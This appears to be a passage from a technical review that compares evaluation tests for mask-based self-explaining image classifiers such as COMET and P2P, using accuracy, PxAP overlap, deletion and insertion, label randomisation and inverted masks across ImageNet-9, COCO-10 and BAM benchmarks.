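The simplest test compares the model's accuracy on new images with that of a classifier trained on whole images. On ImageNet-9, Zhang and colleagues report 94.33% for COMET and 91.16% for a plain ResNet-18. A large drop from the whole-image classifier's accuracy would mean that the masks hide something useful or that the predictor never learned to use what they leave visible.

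Accuracy that doesn't drop on masked images is weak evidence that the selector chose well. L2X was 96% accurate on handwritten digits with one visible pixel, and classifiers are nearly as accurate on evenly spaced pixels as on a whole photograph. On CIFAR-100, Formby and colleagues' model was 74.9% accurate on masked images without its sparsity loss and 67.2% with it, but without the loss its masks were almost uniformly white and hid nothing. The more accurate model can also be the worse selector. On the credit card task, INVASE selected exactly the right columns and Hide&Seek did not, but Ellinson and colleagues found that Hide&Seek predicted better, with an AUROC of 0.885 against 0.863.

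COMET's gain of three points over the plain classifier also needs explaining, because a masked image cannot contain more information about the class than the original photograph. Zhang and colleagues suggest that removing irrelevant pixels makes the task easier to learn. Model size alone does not explain the gain, since a much larger ResNet-101 reached only 91.96%. COMET's selector might also do some of the classifying and encode the class in the mask. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Vandenhirtz and Vogt tested COMET with an evaluator trained on random masks, which could have ruled out this possibility.

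### Overlap with the annotated object

Localisation tests compare the mask with an outline of the object. Vandenhirtz and Vogt measure the share of the mask that lies on the object:

overlap = |m ∩ m*| / |m|,

where m* is the annotated object and the bars count pixels. Zhang and colleagues use PxAP (pixel average precision), which also takes into account how much of the object the mask covers. They turn the soft mask into a series of binary masks by keeping the pixels above each of 20 thresholds. For each binary mask they compute the precision, which is the overlap score above, and the recall, which is the share of the object that the mask covers. PxAP is the area under the resulting curve:

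PxAP = Σ_k (recall_k − recall_(k−1)) × precision_k.

Suppose a duck covers 40% of a photograph. At a high threshold, the mask keeps 10% of the photograph, all of it on the duck, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.25. At a lower threshold, the mask keeps 40%, and three quarters of that area is on the duck, so precision and recall are both 0.75. At the lowest threshold, the mask keeps everything, so precision is 0.4 and recall is 1. PxAP is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 ≈ 0.73.

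The overlap score favours small masks. When P2P was set to require less confidence, it kept 15% of each ImageNet-9 image instead of 30%, and its overlap rose from 69% to 78%. Comparisons are fair only at equal area, so Vandenhirtz and Vogt matched the other models to P2P's area. PxAP is higher when the whole object is covered, which suits COMET's aim of complete masks. COMET scored 76.38 on ImageNet-9, and the best of the other methods, a post-hoc one, scored 60.67. REAL-X scored 44.05 and RB-AEM 40.61. A random ranking of the pixels would score about 38.5, the percentage of the image that the objects cover. COMET's score fell only to 74.22 when the images had different backgrounds.

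With enough thresholds, PxAP depends only on the order of the mask values, so it cannot detect a mask that is too soft to hide anything. For example, replacing every value m with 0.5 + m/2 would leave the score unchanged, although every pixel would then be at least half visible.

Good overlap also doesn't show that the predictor uses the object, since a selector can encode the class in its choice of which part of the duck to show. A mask can have low overlap even when it correctly shows what the prediction is based on. For example, Vandenhirtz and Vogt suggest that P2P may use pillows to recognise beds and flowers to recognise vases, which lowers its score.

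### Changing the labels

The BAM dataset removes this ambiguity. Its images are objects pasted into unrelated scenes, so the same image can be labelled by its object or by its scene, and only the labelled part helps to predict the label. When Vandenhirtz and Vogt trained P2P on the object labels, 83.0% of its mask was on the object, compared with 22.9% by chance. With the scene labels, 98.2% was on the scene, compared with 77.1% by chance. COMET's results were almost the same, at 82.9% and 98.5%.

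Label randomisation is a harsher version of this test. The developer shuffles the labels, retrains the whole model and compares the new masks with the old ones. If the new masks still outline the object, they probably mark whatever stands out in a picture. COMET passed label randomisation on the artificial flowers. But a model whose masks encode the label would also pass, because its masks change when the labels do.

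### Deletion and insertion

Fidelity tests change an image's pixels and measure how the prediction changes. Deletion removes the most important pixels first, as ranked by their mask values, and the prediction should change quickly. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, and the original prediction should return quickly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits both tests to Petsiuk and colleagues, who designed them for post-hoc methods.

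The usual summary is the area under the curve. Suppose the probability of "duck" starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as the program deletes successive quarters of the image. The area is about 0.23. With a worse ranking, the probability might fall to 0.85, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the area would be about 0.61. Instead of the class probability, Zhang and colleagues record accuracy after removing the top 5%, 10% and 20% of pixels, and Vandenhirtz and Vogt record how often the model keeps its original prediction.

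COMET's deletion result is striking. Without the top 5% of pixels, its accuracy on ImageNet-9 fell from 94.33% to 10.64%, about the 11.1% expected from guessing. To judge such a drop, we need to know how much damage any missing pixels would do. Zhang and colleagues did not include this control in their deletion test, but elsewhere they report accuracy with a random 10% of pixels removed:

| Model | Intact images | Random 10% removed | Top 10% removed |
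|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 94.3% | 74.8% | 8.7% |
| REAL-X | 66.1% | 54.0% | 23.7% |
| DiET | 73.4% | 54.7% | 26.0% |
| B-cos | 75.2% | 59.8% | 42.7% |
| RB-AEM | 78.4% | 50.3% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM | 91.2% | 66.5% | 79.9% |

In the last two rows, removing random pixels did more harm than removing the pixels marked as important. This is probably because RB-AEM and Grad-CAM mark smooth blobs, and scattered holes disturb a network more than one connected hole of the same size. COMET's drop is much larger than its control's, so its mask does mark pixels that its predictor depends on.

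With the top 20% of pixels removed, COMET's accuracy was 2.07%, well below the roughly 11% expected from guessing among nine equally common classes. Accuracy this low means that the predictions still depend on the true class. The remaining pixels therefore still carry information about the class, and the holes lead the predictor to wrong classes instead of leaving it without evidence.

Deletion may produce images unlike anything in the training data, so *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) reports localisation as well. To reduce the problem, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) adds a version of deletion called ROAD, which fills the holes by interpolation. Deletion also favours larger masks. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), deleting regions that people had marked changed a classifier's output much more than deleting random regions of the same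 area, but masks that covered too much could cause even larger changes. Fidelity and localisation can rank methods differently. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), Score-CAM had the best overlap with the annotated foreground, but on bird photographs the area under its deletion curve, where lower is better, was 2.6 times that of the paper's own method.

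Neither fidelity test detects encoding. If L2X selects a single pixel whose position encodes the digit, deleting that pixel destroys the code, and inserting it restores the code and the prediction, so the model passes both tests perfectly.

### Inverting COMET's masks

Vandenhirtz and Vogt built a variant of COMET that inverts the mask before the image reaches the predictor, so that the important regions are dim and the rest is bright. If the predictor relied on the bright regions, accuracy should fall. On ImageNet-9, accuracy was 94.27% with inverted masks and 94.12% with normal ones, although localisation fell from 63.73% to 24.23%. On COCO-10, accuracy fell only from 88.43% to 87.98%. They conclude that COMET's predictions are independent of its masks, because dimming removes no information that a network needs and the predictor still uses the full image.

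How Vandenhirtz and Vogt trained the inverted version matters here, but they do not explain it. Their BAM results suggest that they most likely trained it as a separate model. If a mask is on the object more often than chance, its complement must be on the object less often than chance. COMET's masks were 82.9% on the object, so their complements would have to be below the 22.9% expected by chance. The inverted version averaged 28.3%, and it varied by 11 points between seeds, while COMET varied by 0.3. Its masks are therefore probably not the complements of COMET's.

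If so, its predictor could have learned to recognise dimmed objects. In that case, the experiment shows that the dimmed regions contain enough information to classify the image, but not that an ordinary COMET model's predictor uses them.

Dimming may not be the only reason for the high accuracy either. If COMET's masks were binary and covered 30% of each ImageNet-9 image, with 64% of that area on the object, they would show object pixels making up 19% of the image. The objects cover 38.5% of the image, so the inverted masks would show the other half of the object and most of the background, which might well be enough to classify the image. Inverting P2P's binary masks would have been a useful control, but Vandenhirtz and Vogt do not report it.

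Vandenhirtz and Vogt's insertion test is better evidence because it examines COMET's predictor as trained. On COCO-10, they kept the 40% of pixels that COMET ranked highest and blacked out the rest, and the model returned to its original prediction only 60% of the time. In the other cases, the lower-ranked pixels had affected the outcome. The black pixels might have confused COMET's predictor, which was trained on dimmed ones, but Vandenhirtz and Vogt answer that black pixels would then also have changed its predictions quickly in the deletion test, and they did not. I find this convincing, but it is not conclusive because the two tests black out different parts of the image.

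COMET's deletion results differ between the two papers, best in one and poor in the other, but the models tested were rather different. Vandenhirtz and Vogt used the loss from COMET's code repository instead of the published one. Their predictor was a pretrained vision transformer, which copes better with missing patches than a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and they allowed a larger selected area. The top 5% of pixels is half of the selected area if that area covers 10% of the image, but only a sixth if it covers 30%.

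The results are compatible even for a single model, because a predictor can fail without the bright pixels and still use the dimmed ones. I would therefore treat COMET's mask as a good heat map, which ranks pixels by importance but does not limit what the predictor can use. To check a particular COMET model, a developer could round its masks to 0 and 1, fill the hidden part with the average colour and see how often the prediction changes. If it changes often, the dimmed pixels probably mattered, although the predictor may also be reacting to the unfamiliar fill. Retraining the predictor on the rounded masks would show how accurate the model can be without the dimmed pixels.

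### The same models in two benchmarks

Both papers also tested REAL-X, RB-AEM, B-cos and DiET on ImageNet-9. B-cos has no selector, and its output is a weighted sum of the input pixels. DiET starts from an existing classifier and trains a copy to give the same predictions when unimportant pixels are missing. It rounds the masks towards 0 and 1 in stages.

| Model | Accuracy, Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy, Vandenhirtz and Vogt | Overlap, Vandenhirtz and Vogt |
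|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 91.16% | 94.45% | – |
| COMET | 94.33% | 94.12% | 63.73% |
| P2P | – | 94.42% | 69.25% |
| B-cos | 75.21% | 92.18% | 53.26% |
| REAL-X | 66.13% | 89.31% | 56.13% |
| RB-AEM | 78.40% | 81.67% | 32.52% |
| DiET | 73.41% | 30.62% | 38.54% |

REAL-X scored 23 points higher in the second paper than in the first, and DiET scored 43 points lower. The plain classifier's score changed by only three points, so the second benchmark was not simply easier.

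The most obvious difference is pretraining. Zhang and colleagues trained everything from scratch, with a ResNet-18 as the predictor, while Vandenhirtz and Vogt started from a pretrained ViT-Tiny. ViT-Tiny is normally pretrained on ImageNet, which contains ImageNet-9, so it had probably already learned from many of the same photographs. This should help REAL-X in particular, because recognising objects in randomly masked images is hard to learn from 45,405 photographs alone. Zhang and colleagues also set COMET's target area to 10% of the image, while Vandenhirtz and Vogt gave all the models about 30%. The network, the pretraining and the area all changed together, so the tables cannot show how much each contributed.

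DiET's collapse is harder to explain. Vandenhirtz and Vogt blame its procedure for finding masks, which they describe as slow and unstable on large images. But DiET reached 73% in the other paper, so the problem may be the settings or the training time. DiET's accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by 14 points between seeds.

Of the five models in both tables, only COMET kept its rank. REAL-X was the least accurate of the five in one paper but more accurate than two of the others in the other paper, so neither table supports a general ranking of the four methods besides COMET. The comparison also weakens the idea that hiding irrelevant pixels improves accuracy, because COMET's three-point lead over the plain classifier disappeared with a pretrained network.

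### How P2P performs

P2P was about as accurate as the plain classifier on ImageNet-9 and on COCO-10, where P2P scored 89.53% and the plain classifier 89.36%. Its accuracy was 1.3 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points lower on ImageNet. Vandenhirtz and Vogt could compare masks with outlines of real objects on two datasets, and P2P's masks matched the outlines best on both. On COCO-10, its overlap was 47.0%, and the next best were COMET with 36.4% and B-cos with 34.6%.

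REAL-X did better than Vandenhirtz and Vogt suggest when they write that it struggles with real-world data. It was 69.1% accurate on ImageNet, slightly more than P2P's 68.7%, and about four to six points behind P2P on the three smaller datasets. That is a moderate loss of accuracy in exchange for a predictor that cannot learn a code from the selector.

P2P also had the steepest insertion curves, but binary masks guarantee part of this result. The test starts from a black image and adds pixels from the masked image, where everything outside P2P's selection is already black. Once all the selected pixels are added, the image is identical to the predictor's original input, so the original prediction must return. This explains why a version of P2P with a fixed mask area did better than the adaptive version once the share of inserted pixels exceeded that area. By then every fixed mask was complete,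 while some of the adaptive masks were larger and still missing pixels. The curve is informative before the masks are complete, and P2P also recovered its predictions quickly in that range.

None of these results rules out encoding, because P2P trains its selector and predictor jointly. Vandenhirtz and Vogt did not test P2P with an evaluator, and that test would be the most useful addition to their benchmark.

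### Comparisons from 2026

More recent papers have not settled the question, because most use other baselines or, like Ellinson and colleagues, test mainly on tabular data. *PatchGen* (Tan, Yu and Yang, 2026) selects patches softly after a network has processed the image, and evaluates the result mainly by accuracy on new kinds of images and unknown classes.

Formby and colleagues tested their soft masks on photographs and medical scans. On ImageNet, the model was 68.0% accurate with masks, and a plain ResNet-18 was 70.2% accurate. The average mask value was about 50%. P2P lost a similar amount of accuracy at a similar area, but the networks differ and soft masks hide less. To test fidelity, they used 500 images to compare the masks with occlusion, a post-hoc method that covers one patch at a time. The areas under the insertion curves were almost equal, at 57.5% for the masks and 57.2% for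 occlusion. The masks had a slightly larger advantage on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 16.0% against 18.7%. When objects were pasted onto new backgrounds, accuracy was 60.0% with masks and 57.2% for the plain classifier.

Their ultrasound results are a warning for medical applications. The scans contain a lot of black background, and hiding it was enough to satisfy the sparsity loss. The masks often just kept the centre of the scan, yet accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 95.8% for the plain classifier. For such images, developers should measure the selected area as a share of the visible tissue rather than of the whole picture.

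### Which test reveals which failure

A model can pass most of these tests and still fail in a way that only one would reveal. With late masking, for example, a mask can fit the object perfectly while the features under it describe something else. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) found that in pretrained vision transformers, the features of one part of an object contain a lot of information about its other parts.

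| Failure | Test that reveals it | Tests the model can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocking | Train a fresh predictor on another region of the same size and compare the losses | Deletion and insertion |
| Encoding | Compare an evaluator trained on random masks with a classifier trained on the selector's masks | Accuracy, overlap, deletion, insertion, label randomisation |
| Incompleteness | Round the masks to 0 and 1, then train a new classifier on the hidden part | Accuracy, overlap, insertion |
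| Dimmed pixels that remain readable | Round the masks to 0 and 1 and see whether predictions change | Accuracy, overlap, PxAP |
| Evenly scattered pixels | Compare the overlap with that of a random mask | Accuracy |
| Hidden content that leaks through late masking | Fix the mask, change the hidden background and see whether the output changes | Accuracy, overlap, PxAP |
| Background shortcut | Swap the backgrounds and measure accuracy in each group | Accuracy on ordinary test images, deletion, insertion |
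| Masks that mark whatever stands out | Shuffle the labels and retrain, or train on object and scene labels in turn | Accuracy, overlap, PxAP |
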